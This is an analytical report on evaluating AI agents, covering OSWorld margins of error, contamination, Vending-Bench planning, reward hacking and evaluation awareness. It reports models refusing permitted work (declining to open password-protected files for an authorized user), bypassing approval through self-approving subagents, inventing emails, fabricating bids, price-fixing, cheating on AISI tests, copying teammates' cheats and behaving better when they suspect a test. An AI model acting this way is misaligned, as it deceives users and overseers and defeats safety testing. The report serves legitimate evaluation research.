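A score of 80% on 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks has a margin of error of about four points either way. Opus 4.8's score of 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks has a margin of about eight points, so it is consistent with a true completion rate anywhere from 13% to 28%. Halving that margin would require four times as many tasks, which means writing another 324. Running all 432 would cost about $31,000 at Opus 4.8's $72 per attempt.

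Repeating the test, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 5, reduces only part of this error. Real agents fall between two extremes. If an agent had an 80% chance of passing each task, five runs would cut the margin of error from about four points to two. If it always passed the same 80% of tasks, all five runs would give the same results and the margin would stay at about four points.

The margin of error for the gap between two models' scores is larger than the margin for either score. Opus 4.8 scored just over two points higher than Sonnet 5 on OSWorld-Verified. If each model had attempted a different set of 361 tasks, the margin for that gap would be 5.6 points, and the lead would be very weak evidence that Opus 4.8 is better. The 10-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld 2.0 only just exceeds its margin of nine points.

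But the models attempted the same tasks, so a tester can compare them task by task. Tasks that both models pass or both fail cancel out, and only the others matter. If the first model alone passes b tasks and the second alone passes c, then:

gap = (b − c) / n

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Two models' overall scores aren't enough to tell whether one is better, because the margin of error on the gap depends on how many tasks they got different results on. Suppose they differ on only 12 of 361 tasks, and the first model wins ten of them. The gap is 2.2 points and the margin of error is 1.9, so the first model is probably better. If they instead differ on 60 tasks and the first wins 34, the gap is still 2.2 points, but the margin of error is 4.2, and the lead could easily be luck.

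Pairing helps most when agents are consistent. Two models as inconsistent as GPT-5 mini was on ComponentBench would differ on many tasks by chance, which widens the margin of error. A paired comparison also requires results for individual tasks. ARC Prize publishes these for its first two benchmarks and game replays for its third, but a launch announcement usually gives only the total score.

None of these margins account for choosing a score because it was high. The 99.9% in OpenAI's announcement is the best of six adapter runs, one at each effort setting, and ARC Prize runs each setting only once. The choice hardly matters here because the other five runs scored at least 96.7%, but it would matter on a test where scores vary more.

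Selecting results task by task has a stronger effect. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program. They first ran Opus 4.8, then used the stronger Fable 5 to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the higher of the two scores. They disclose this procedure, and their harness may well be excellent, but the result isn't comparable with a score from a single run. An agent with an 80% chance on every task would reach 96% if it got a second try at each failure.

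### Public tasks and leaked answers

OSWorld's tasks are public, and so are the files its graders use as correct answers, which XLANG Lab keeps on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Anyone can therefore run the benchmark and find faults in it, but a model may also have seen the answers in training (contamination), and an agent with web access could find them during the test. Dong and colleagues add that in a company's private test, the answers may be in the index that the agent searches, or the company may have trained a model on logs from earlier evaluations.

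A developer can also train on the test environment without using the test's answers. Steel.dev notes that The AGI Company trained OSAgent on OSWorld's virtual machines as well as on its own browser environments. The company reported a score of 76.3% in October 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62%. This training is legitimate, but it makes the score a weaker guide to how OSAgent would do with software it hadn't trained on.

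The most direct protection is to keep the tasks secret. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that ARC Prize takes its top scores only from tasks it hasn't published. It calls this set "semi-private" because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the developer's servers. It bars developers from keeping the data and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also leaves web search off, because a model's search query could reveal a secret task. OSWorld 2.0 can't easily turn off web search, since some of its tasks involve looking things up on the open web.

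A tester can look for contamination by comparing scores on public and secret tasks. ARC Prize considers the public games in ARC-AGI-3 harder and expects models to do better on the semi-private ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games in the official harness, with 13.3% against 7.8% on the semi-private games. Exposure to the public games could explain this, but so could chance. The 5.5-point gap is well within the 15 points that ARC Prize allows when it verifies outside submissions.

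Another check is to use tasks newer than the model's training data. After Astra scored 100% on a hacking benchmark, OpenAI built a second version from software flaws discovered in the previous three months because it was concerned that the model might have seen the older ones. Such tasks are useful only for a short time. They may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a lower score doesn't prove contamination.

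### Who ran the test?

The 11 highest scores on Steel.dev's OSWorld-Verified list all come from the developers of the models or systems. Developers have an interest in high scores, and they choose the settings and decide which results to publish. Even so, there is little sign that Anthropic inflated its OSWorld results. It reported 61.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 72.5% for Sonnet 4.6, while XLANG Lab measured 62.9% and 72.1%. Chance could account for both differences.

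Developers also know best how to run their own models. Anthropic found the fault that had lowered Sonnet 4.6's OSWorld score, which an outside tester might have missed. Less than three weeks after releasing the model, Anthropic also lowered its BrowseComp score from 74.7% to 74.0%, because better checks had found nine more answers that the model reached by unintended routes. Anthropic marked those answers wrong without rerunning the test.

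Independent testers are useful mainly because they treat all models alike and publish bad results too. ARC Prize's policy is to publish results within 30 days of a model's release, whatever the score, and not to let sponsors delay or edit anything. It accepts donations from AI developers but discloses them, and it bars staff with a stake in a company from decisions about testing it.

Independent scores can still be inaccurate. If OpenAI is right about the settings, ARC Prize's standard harness greatly understated what Sol could do in OpenAI's own products. Outside testers also have less money. ARC Prize's policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, which seems inconsistent with the $17,000 to $50,000 it lists for the Astra runs. Those costs probably explain why it doesn't repeat runs and average the results.

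### What a usable report contains

Steel.dev lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 82.0% on OSWorld-Verified and Sonnet 5 at 81.2%. Xiaomi didn't state the step limit, the number of runs or the harness settings, so nobody can tell whether MiMo's score is really higher. Anthropic stated all three, so another tester could try to reproduce Sonnet's score.

At a minimum, a report needs to state:

- the exact model, its effort setting and the date of the test
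- the release of the benchmark, the number of tasks counted and any that the tester left out
- the harness, including its tools, its limits on steps and tokens, what it does with old context and whether the agent could search the web
- the scoring rule and any known error rate of the grader
- the number of runs, the margin of error and whether the score is an average or the best result
- who ran the test and what it cost

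Dong and colleagues would also have testers report the operating system and application versions, since a button that moves between versions can change the result. They want testers to release the trajectories with screenshots, because an outsider can't check the grader without them. When they took the screenshots away, their two model reviewers found fewer correct solutions among the recorded failures. The count fell from 14 to 8 for one reviewer and from 10 to 6 for the other.

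Trajectories can also show developers what to fix. Of the 122 real failures in the audit, 36 came mainly from an agent repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen continued to show "No Results". Only 17 failures came from execution errors such as clicking in the wrong place. A developer who saw only the success rate might work on click accuracy, when helping the agent notice that an action had no effect could prevent more failures.

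## Do models make plans they were not trained to make?

The record of a run can show behavior that nobody set out to test. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, it described how the model won Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business contest between AI models. Sonnet invested heavily in capacity for the first ten simulated months, spending much more than its competitors, then switched abruptly to pursuing profit for the rest of the year. Anthropic thinks the timing of this switch helped Sonnet finish well ahead.

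This looks like a plan that took most of a year to produce results, and as far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, nobody taught it to the model. Experiments show that other neural networks can learn to plan without a planner to copy. The Sonnet story is much weaker evidence, because a simpler explanation fits it about as well.

### A year of selling snacks

The startup Andon Labs built the simulation. Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed the original version, Vending-Bench, to test whether an agent can keep doing a simple job for a long time. Each part of running a vending machine is easy, but the agents often got worse as the run went on.

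Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, manages its stock and sets prices. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens.

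In the Arena version, several agents each run one machine in the same place. They compete for customers and can email, trade with and pay one another. In a round held in July, the agents knew their rivals were AI models but not which model ran which machine, because they all went by human names.

| Version and date | Model | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, high effort | $6,625 |
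| One agent, February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort | $7,204 |
| One agent, February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| One agent, July 2026 | Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Arena, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 |
| Arena, July 2026 | Opus 5 | about $7,000 |
| Arena, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | about $3,200 |

*The February figures come from Anthropic and the July ones from TechFeed.*

Working alone, Sonnet 4.6 ended with 90% of Opus 4.6's balance, and a run cost $265, compared with $682 for Opus 4.6. Balances from the Arena are harder to compare because they depend on the rivals. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, so even Opus 5's record is less than a fifth of that estimate.

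More expensive models released after Sonnet 4.6 didn't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models, although it wrote far more about strategy. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes, including "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN", yet its vending machine was often mostly empty. A written plan is therefore poor evidence of good planning. Andon Labs suspects that the model's memory was the problem. Opus 4.8 did better at high effort than at maximum effort, where it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so the system had to compact its history more than twice as often.

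Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Over five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing, but it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids and broke truces. No comparable results seem to exist for the mid-tier models that followed Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 has no section on Vending-Bench.

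It is doubtful that Sonnet 4.6's win shows what a million-token context window makes possible, though Anthropic presents it as an example. A run of 60 million tokens wouldn't fit in the window, and according to Anthropic's system card, Vending-Bench 2 uses its own system for managing context. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a page on a summary site, gives the context limit as 69,000 tokens. If that is right and also applies to the Arena, Sonnet had to carry its strategy from month to month in notes or summaries. GraphWalks is better evidence of its long-context reasoning, since Sonnet scored 73.8% there on breadth-first search at a million tokens, nearly twice Opus 4.6's score.

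### What "not trained to" can mean

Anthropic called Sonnet's strategy "new" but didn't explain how the model arrived at it. "Nobody trained it to do that" could refer to the tasks used in training, the texts in the training data, or the results that training rewarded, and each claim needs different evidence.

The narrowest claim is that the model never practiced on Vending-Bench or anything close to it. Public documents can't confirm or rule this out. Anthropic describes the training data for Sonnet 5, the next model in the line, as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It then trained the model further to behave as an assistant with certain values. This description is too general to show whether the training included simulated shops. Anthropic could give a more specific answer, as it did when it told METR that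 it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on any of METR's public tasks.

The training data of a language model trained on the internet almost certainly included examples of such a plan to imitate. Company histories, business school cases and guides to strategy games all describe expanding early and taking profits late.

The third claim is that training never rewarded the model for results that came long after the choices that produced them. Developers now train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good outcome. If some of those tasks were long and the reward came only at the end, training would have favored early investment in general, even if no task involved a vending machine. Anthropic's description leaves out how long the tasks were and what earned a reward. Andon Labs assumes that rewards in training explain some of the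 misbehavior it sees.

So the published information contradicts the claim about examples but does not settle the other two. Studying small systems whose entire training is known, or examining the internals of a larger one, is an easier way to find out whether a network can learn to plan.

### Plans inside a network

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used rhymes to test whether a language model, which writes one token at a time, can think further ahead than the next word. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit".

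To see when the model had chosen the word that would end the second line, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model from "features", patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognizable idea. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Over 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

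The intervention makes this convincing because changing the "rabbit" feature also changed the words that led up to the rhyme. The feature's activity alone might have been a side effect. However, the plan covers fewer than ten words, and the method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

Ordinary language-model training also rewards computation that helps predict words beyond the next one. The model's internal state at one word feeds into its predictions of all later words, so training can adjust how it processes the first line to make the end of the second easier to predict. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares normal models with models whose training blocked this adjustment. Normal training produced preparation on an artificial task designed to require it. On ordinary text, the two kinds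 of model differed little, which suggests that what helps with the next word usually helps with later ones too. The difference grew somewhat in larger models.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of poem to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found that it improvised the rhymes instead of planning them. On short programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes didn't, even when the problems were similar. Further training as an assistant refined the model's existing planning but didn't create it. A result for one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, and nobody has published such a study of a Sonnet model choosing a business strategy.

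The clearest case of planning without a built-in planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on Sokoban by trial and error, with no search program, no explicit model of how the game works and no solutions to imitate. The network solved more levels when it was given a few extra steps before its first move, as one would expect if it used them to plan.

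*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) later examined what the network did with that time. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's internal state. For each square of the warehouse, the probes predicted whether the player would later step there or push a box there, and from which direction. The predicted routes grew and changed as the network processed the level, and the network dropped routes that turned out to be bad. When the researchers wrote a different route into the internal state, the network usually followed it. The network began forming these routes at around the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra time. *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network sometimes paced in circles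 at the start of hard levels, which gave it time to work out a solution.

This is strong evidence that a network can learn to plan without plans to imitate. But the network practiced on this exact task and was rewarded for finishing levels, so the result is not evidence about planning without such practice and reward.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best move two turns ahead could be read from inside Leela Chess Zero's neural network, with 92% accuracy on a selected set of positions. The network did this without running a search, but Leela's developers had trained it to predict the moves that a search program preferred, so it had a planner's results to learn from.

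Sonnet 4.6 differs from the Sokoban network in almost every respect that matters here. Its training data included writing about business, its training is mostly secret, and any plan it made lasted for thousands of messages, most of which it could no longer see. But the Sokoban research does show that it is plausible for a trained network to make plans.

### Simpler explanations

Sonnet could have recognized a familiar situation and copied what people in business books do. Human managers learn from books too, so this isn't necessarily a criticism. But a copied strategy may fail when the situation changes in a way the books don't cover, while an agent that works out its strategy from the rules should adapt.

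One way to separate the two is to disguise a familiar problem. Many texts discuss Blocksworld, a classic planning exercise about stacking blocks. The "Mystery" version replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words but keeps the logic the same. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) compared the two versions in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the normal problems, but none solved even 5% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before it answered, solved 97.8% of the normal problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The ordinary models evidently relied on familiar wording, and o1-preview relied on it much less. Today's models would surely do better, but the comparison is still useful, and someone could run it on Vending-Bench by giving the snacks and machines meaningless names.

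Someone may also have read the strategy into the results afterwards. Anthropic doesn't state how many Arena runs its description covers. If each agent had a 10% chance in each run of doing something that looks like a clever plan, four agents over five runs would have 20 chances, and the probability of at least one such case would be 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Luck would be a poor explanation if the turn happened at about the same time in every run, but a good one if it happened in only one run.

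Anthropic's claim that the timing helped is also hard to judge from the outcome alone. A tester could easily check it in a simulation by saving the game at the end of month ten, continuing it several times with the turn and several times with heavy investment, and comparing the final balances.

Any sensible shopkeeper with a closing date stops reordering, and on a chart of the bank balance, that alone looks like a change of strategy. The agent's instructions are to maximize its bank balance after a year, and that balance excludes the value of unsold stock. If an agent with $1,000 worth of snacks stops reordering two months before the end, its balance rises sharply as the snacks sell, although the agent was worth nearly as much before. A chart that included the value of the stock would show no sharp turn. The choice of chart can't explain the whole pattern, though, because Anthropic says Sonnet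 also spent much more than its competitors in the early months.

The same problem is central to a longer-running dispute about sudden improvements between models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored about as well as guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

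Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from strict scoring. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, a model can improve steadily on single digits for a long time before it gets whole answers right. When they scored the same arithmetic answers by how many characters needed correcting, performance rose smoothly instead of jumping. More than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules.

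Some jumps may still be real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain quality and then improved, even under smooth scoring rules. Still, the dispute means that a sudden change on a chart, whether between two models or two months of a simulation, needs checking against a second measure before anyone infers a new ability.

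### Make the game longer

The most direct way to tell a planner from an agent with a habit is to change when the game ends. The Arena gives each agent only one machine, so suppose a tester alters it to let agents buy more. A machine costs $600, earns $100 a month and is worth nothing when the game is over:

profit = $100 × months left − $600

A machine has to run for six months to pay for itself, so the last purchase that breaks even is at the start of month 7 in a 12-month game and month 19 in a 24-month game.

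| Bought at the start of | Profit in a 12-month game | Profit in a 24-month game |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | $600 | $1,800 |
| Month 7 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Month 10 | −$300 | $900 |
| Month 13 | | $600 |
| Month 19 | | $0 |
| Month 22 | | −$300 |

An agent that always buys until month 7 out of habit will do so in both games. If it buys one machine a month, it misses 11 profitable purchases in the longer game and gives up $6,600. An agent that plans will keep buying in that game until about month 18 or 19.

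A third type of agent might have learned a rule of thumb, such as investing for the first half and taking profits in the second. It would also move its stopping point later in the longer game, but only to month 13, which would cost it $1,500. The tester therefore has to check whether the agent stops at the right time, not just whether it stops later.

The predicted stopping dates are six months apart, so five one-year runs and five two-year runs would probably distinguish them, unless the agent's timing varies a lot between runs. Sonnet 4.6 costs $265 per simulated year, so the experiment would cost about $4,000.

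The same arithmetic raises doubts about the original story. In this example, a machine bought in month 10 loses $300. Investing for ten months out of 12 is good planning only if the last purchases pay for themselves within two or three months, which is plausible for snacks but much less so for equipment. Anthropic doesn't explain what Sonnet's "capacity" consisted of, but if it was mostly stock, the turn may have been little more than selling off inventory before closing.

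Suppose the game has no fixed end date but has a 10% chance of ending after every month. A machine then earns for ten months on average and has an expected profit of $400, no matter when the agent buys it, so a planner has no reason to stop buying. An agent that still switches from buying machines to taking profits after ten months is following a habit or a story rather than planning.

Even an agent that passes all of these tests might not have planned anything in month 1. It could check each month whether another machine would pay for itself, and stop buying on the same date. That is sensible, but it isn't a ten-month plan. To detect such a plan, the tester needs to offer a purchase that makes sense only because of what the agent will do later. For example, a warehouse might be on offer only in month 1, cost $500 and raise the earnings of every machine by $20 a month. It would lose money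 with one machine, bringing in only $240 in a year, but would bring in at least $1,100 with five machines from month 2 onward. An agent that buys the warehouse first and then the machines has looked ahead, particularly if its notes from month 1 give that reason.

### Behavior nobody thought to look for

All these tests check for a pattern that someone has already described. Vending-Bench 2 reports a single number, and an agent can reach $7,000 by careful stocking, hard bargaining or price-fixing. According to *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a newer vending simulation, some evaluations of long tasks also measure intermediate progress, break performance down by type of skill, or trace gains and losses to particular actions. These measures help, but a designer still has to choose the categories in advance.

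A test's design can also prevent a behavior from appearing. In the single-agent version of Vending-Bench 2, an agent can't form a price cartel because it has no rivals, and a one-year game is too short to show a two-year plan. Effort settings matter too, since a tester who ran Opus 4.8 only at maximum effort would have underestimated the model.

Rare behavior is easy to miss even when the test allows it. If an agent does something in 5% of runs, there is a 77% chance that it won't happen in any of five runs (0.95^5). After noticing that Fable 5 had started every cartel in the five Arena runs, Andon Labs ran more simulations to check. In one set, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten.

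Andon Labs found the collusion by examining what the agents wrote, including their private reasoning. Each agent writes 3,000 to 6,000 messages per run, so five runs with three agents produce 45,000 to 90,000 messages. A person looking for unexpected behavior would need 125 to 250 hours to read them all at ten seconds each. Another model can read them much faster, but if its instructions mention only price-fixing, it may miss an agent that has quietly made a competitor depend on it for supplies.

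## What happens when an agent solves a test in a way its designers did not intend?

People who read agents' trajectories often find attempts that succeeded in ways the test's designers did not intend. Some of these are legitimate, such as filling in a spreadsheet with a short program. In others, the agent gets credit for work it hasn't done, or finds the test's answers on the web. A model may also behave better because it has recognized that it is being tested, and the record of the run can then look normal.

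| What the agent did | Did it do the work? | Would it help a real user? | Fair scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote code instead of clicking | Yes | Usually | Full credit, unless the test is about clicking |
| Satisfied the grader without doing the task | No | No | No credit |
| Found a leaked answer | No | No, since real questions have no answer key | No credit, or a new attempt without the leak |
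| Behaved well because it recognized a test | Yes | Not necessarily | Credit, but as weak evidence about real use |

### Is it cheating to write code?

Code, APIs and files made up 78% of GPT-5.5's actions on OSWorld 2.0, and Steelman Labs treats this as avoidance of the graphical interface. On that view, the score overstates what the agent could do with software that has only a graphical interface. For example, an agent that books a hotel through the website's internal API hasn't shown that it can fill in the booking form.

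The opposite view is that the agent succeeded, because the user asked for a hotel room and got one. Most managers would be pleased with an employee who wrote a script for a tedious job.

These views are compatible. GPT-5.5's score fairly measures how much work it finished, but poorly predicts how it would do with a program that has no API. Testers can check this by running the same tasks with and without code tools. Artificial Analysis did this with office tasks, and the best models lost only two or three points when they had to use the browser. The same comparison on OSWorld 2.0 would show how much of GPT-5.5's score depends on code.

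It is harder to settle whether an agent had permission to take an unintended route. In one of its own tests, Anthropic lists using a hidden API endpoint as an obviously unwanted shortcut, yet GPT-5.5 booked a hotel through much the same kind of interface. But Anthropic's test blocks the intended route first, so an agent that continues without asking has bypassed the block, whereas both routes were open to GPT-5.5.

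Developers can find their own models' behavior hard to classify. In a customer service test, Claude Opus 4.5 found an indirect way to make a change that a customer wanted but the rules prohibited. The benchmark marked this as a failure. Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, said that its customers value this kind of creative problem solving, but that in other contexts a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking. The model stopped doing it when Anthropic rewrote the rules to exclude every path to the change, which suggests that it was exploiting a gap in the wording rather than ignoring the rules.

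### Shortcuts on impossible tasks

Reward hacking is easiest to measure on tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. The agent should report the problem, so any apparent success must be a workaround. Anthropic runs impossible coding tasks with and without an instruction not to cheat, and has a similar test for graphical tasks. The table includes figures from *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card.

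| Model | Coding, no instruction | Coding, told not to cheat | Graphical tasks, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% | |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 28% | 20.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% | 31.6% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 3.8% |

*Share of attempts with an unauthorized workaround. The coding figures for the first three models come from Sonnet 4.6's system card, and the rest from Section 4a.*

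The instruction lowers every model's coding rate, but each rate stays at or above 20%. Differences between models are less certain. Allowing for rounding, all the coding rates are multiples of 2.5 points, which is consistent with 40 attempts per setting. With 40 attempts, a rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 15 points. Opus 4.6's rate with the instruction is 23% in one system card and 37.5% in the other, which would be a difference of six attempts out of 40.

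For the graphical tasks, Anthropic edits the virtual computer so that the intended solution no longer works but an unwanted shortcut is available. By default, Sonnet 4.6 was substantially more likely than earlier models to take a workaround. For example, when told to forward an email that didn't exist, it occasionally invented one and sent it. Anthropic says it could easily reduce this behavior by discouraging it in the system prompt, which was not true of Opus 4.6. But the rate with that instruction was still 20.6%, which is high for a problem with an easy fix. *Section 4a* has no percentages for runs without the instruction, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

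A model that behaves well when programming may not do so when using a graphical interface. On ordinary coding tasks that offered a chance to cheat, Sonnet 4.6 never cheated, and it was more careful about risky actions than Opus 4.6. Through a graphical interface, it filled in spreadsheets for obviously criminal businesses, which it refused to do in other settings. It also refused to open a company's password-protected files for a user who had supplied the password.

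The system card for Sonnet 5 has no section on the graphical test. In a broader automated audit, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was less likely than Sonnet 4.6 to ignore explicit constraints or use tools recklessly. But it sometimes skipped human approval, such as by creating a subagent to approve its own work or deleting information when it was supposed to ask first. This was rare overall, but slightly more common than in the more expensive models. Some early outside users also reported overeager workarounds when they had deliberately withheld a tool. No comparable rates seem to exist for Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra.

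Anthropic is not the only developer with this problem. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined its own hacking tests for cheating, which it defined as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated without being prompted to, and when asked afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. Some models cheated despite knowing the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway, while Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions.

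### Leaked answers on BrowseComp

An agent that searches the web for BrowseComp may find answers that someone has posted online. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task with information that the designers didn't intend it to have and that wouldn't exist in the real situation.

Anthropic corrected Sonnet 4.6's score in March 2026 after upgrading its program for detecting cheating. The correction also covered a setup with several agents, and Anthropic made similar corrections for Opus 4.6.

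| Model and setup | Before | After | Newly flagged answers | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | Marked them wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | Reran them without the leaks; 5 were still right |
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | Marked them wrong |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | Reran them without the leaks; 8 were still right |

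The changes are too small to affect any comparison between the two models. When Anthropic reran 22 questions without the leaks, the models answered 13 correctly, so an agent that used a leaked answer could often have solved the question without it. A fair score therefore lies between the one that marks all such answers wrong and the one that leaves them all in. If Sonnet's nine single-agent answers had still been correct on a rerun at a rate of five in 11, its score would have been about 74.3%.

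Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so scores from other setups may still reflect leaked answers. In its notes on the correction, Anthropic links to a blog post about evaluation awareness on BrowseComp, which suggests that in at least some of these cases the model had recognized the test.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents increasingly work in teams, where they may read about each other's shortcuts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether reading about them spreads cheating, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by using a trick that the instructions prohibited. An honest agent could submit code that failed the test or report the fault.

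In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could open a file that showed their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

The effect varied a lot between models. One accepted cheat in the file raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, the mid-tier model, and from 44% to 96% for the cheaper Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not hold for other Claude models, since Vaid cites another study in which Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

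Approval seems to be a large part of the explanation. After reading one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had neither that sentence nor any teammates' work to copy. Agents also copied a cheat much less often when the file labeled it rejected. Even so, in one experiment where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. Those agents may simply have learned a trick that works from the record, since no honest solution could pass.

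Whether agents keep cheating seems to depend on what stays in context. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. A long context window might therefore keep a bad example in context for longer, though Vaid didn't test this.

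Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results show that cheating can spread quickly once it starts, but they don't measure how often it starts in real teams.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness has complicated safety testing since at least September 2025. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* quotes Anthropic's admission that Sonnet 4.5 recognized many of its alignment tests as "being tests of some kind".

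The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested. Sonnet 5 did so in about 6% of the transcripts in Anthropic's automated audit, mostly in the most extreme scenarios, and significantly more often than earlier models did.

A second method is to end a transcript with a question asking the model to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely it is that the interaction was a test. Anthropic asks three times and averages the answers.

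The third method examines the model's internal activity. Anthropic gives the model two nearly identical prompts, one stating that the AI is undergoing testing and the other that it is having a conversation, and uses the difference in internal activity as a probe. It then measures how strongly the same pattern appears in 300 tokens from a transcript. Anthropic combines this probe with two others, one for signs that someone is monitoring the model and one for behaving differently under observation.

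These scores mean little until the tester compares them with scores for real use. Anthropic calculates the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Suppose two test transcripts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The test transcript scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the result is 0.75. A result of 0.5 means the measure can't distinguish tests from real use, and a result of 1 means every test transcript scores higher than every real one.

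On this measure, Sonnet 5 could recognize invented scenarios in which another model simulated all the users and tools. The probes and the model's own ratings gave conflicting results for more realistic tests. It couldn't distinguish scenarios based on real programming sessions from the sessions themselves according to the probes, but it could according to its ratings. It couldn't recognize invented scenarios that ran in a real coding environment, according to the same ratings.

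Both methods have weaknesses that could explain the conflict. A probe may respond to something that merely accompanies tests, such as an artificial writing style. The added question introduces something that may have been absent from the model's reasoning during the task.

### What awareness does to safety results

Suppose a model takes unauthorized shortcuts in 1% of sessions it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 80% of the test scenarios, the tester will measure a rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. A later model that is better at spotting tests would look safer even if it took shortcuts just as often in real sessions.

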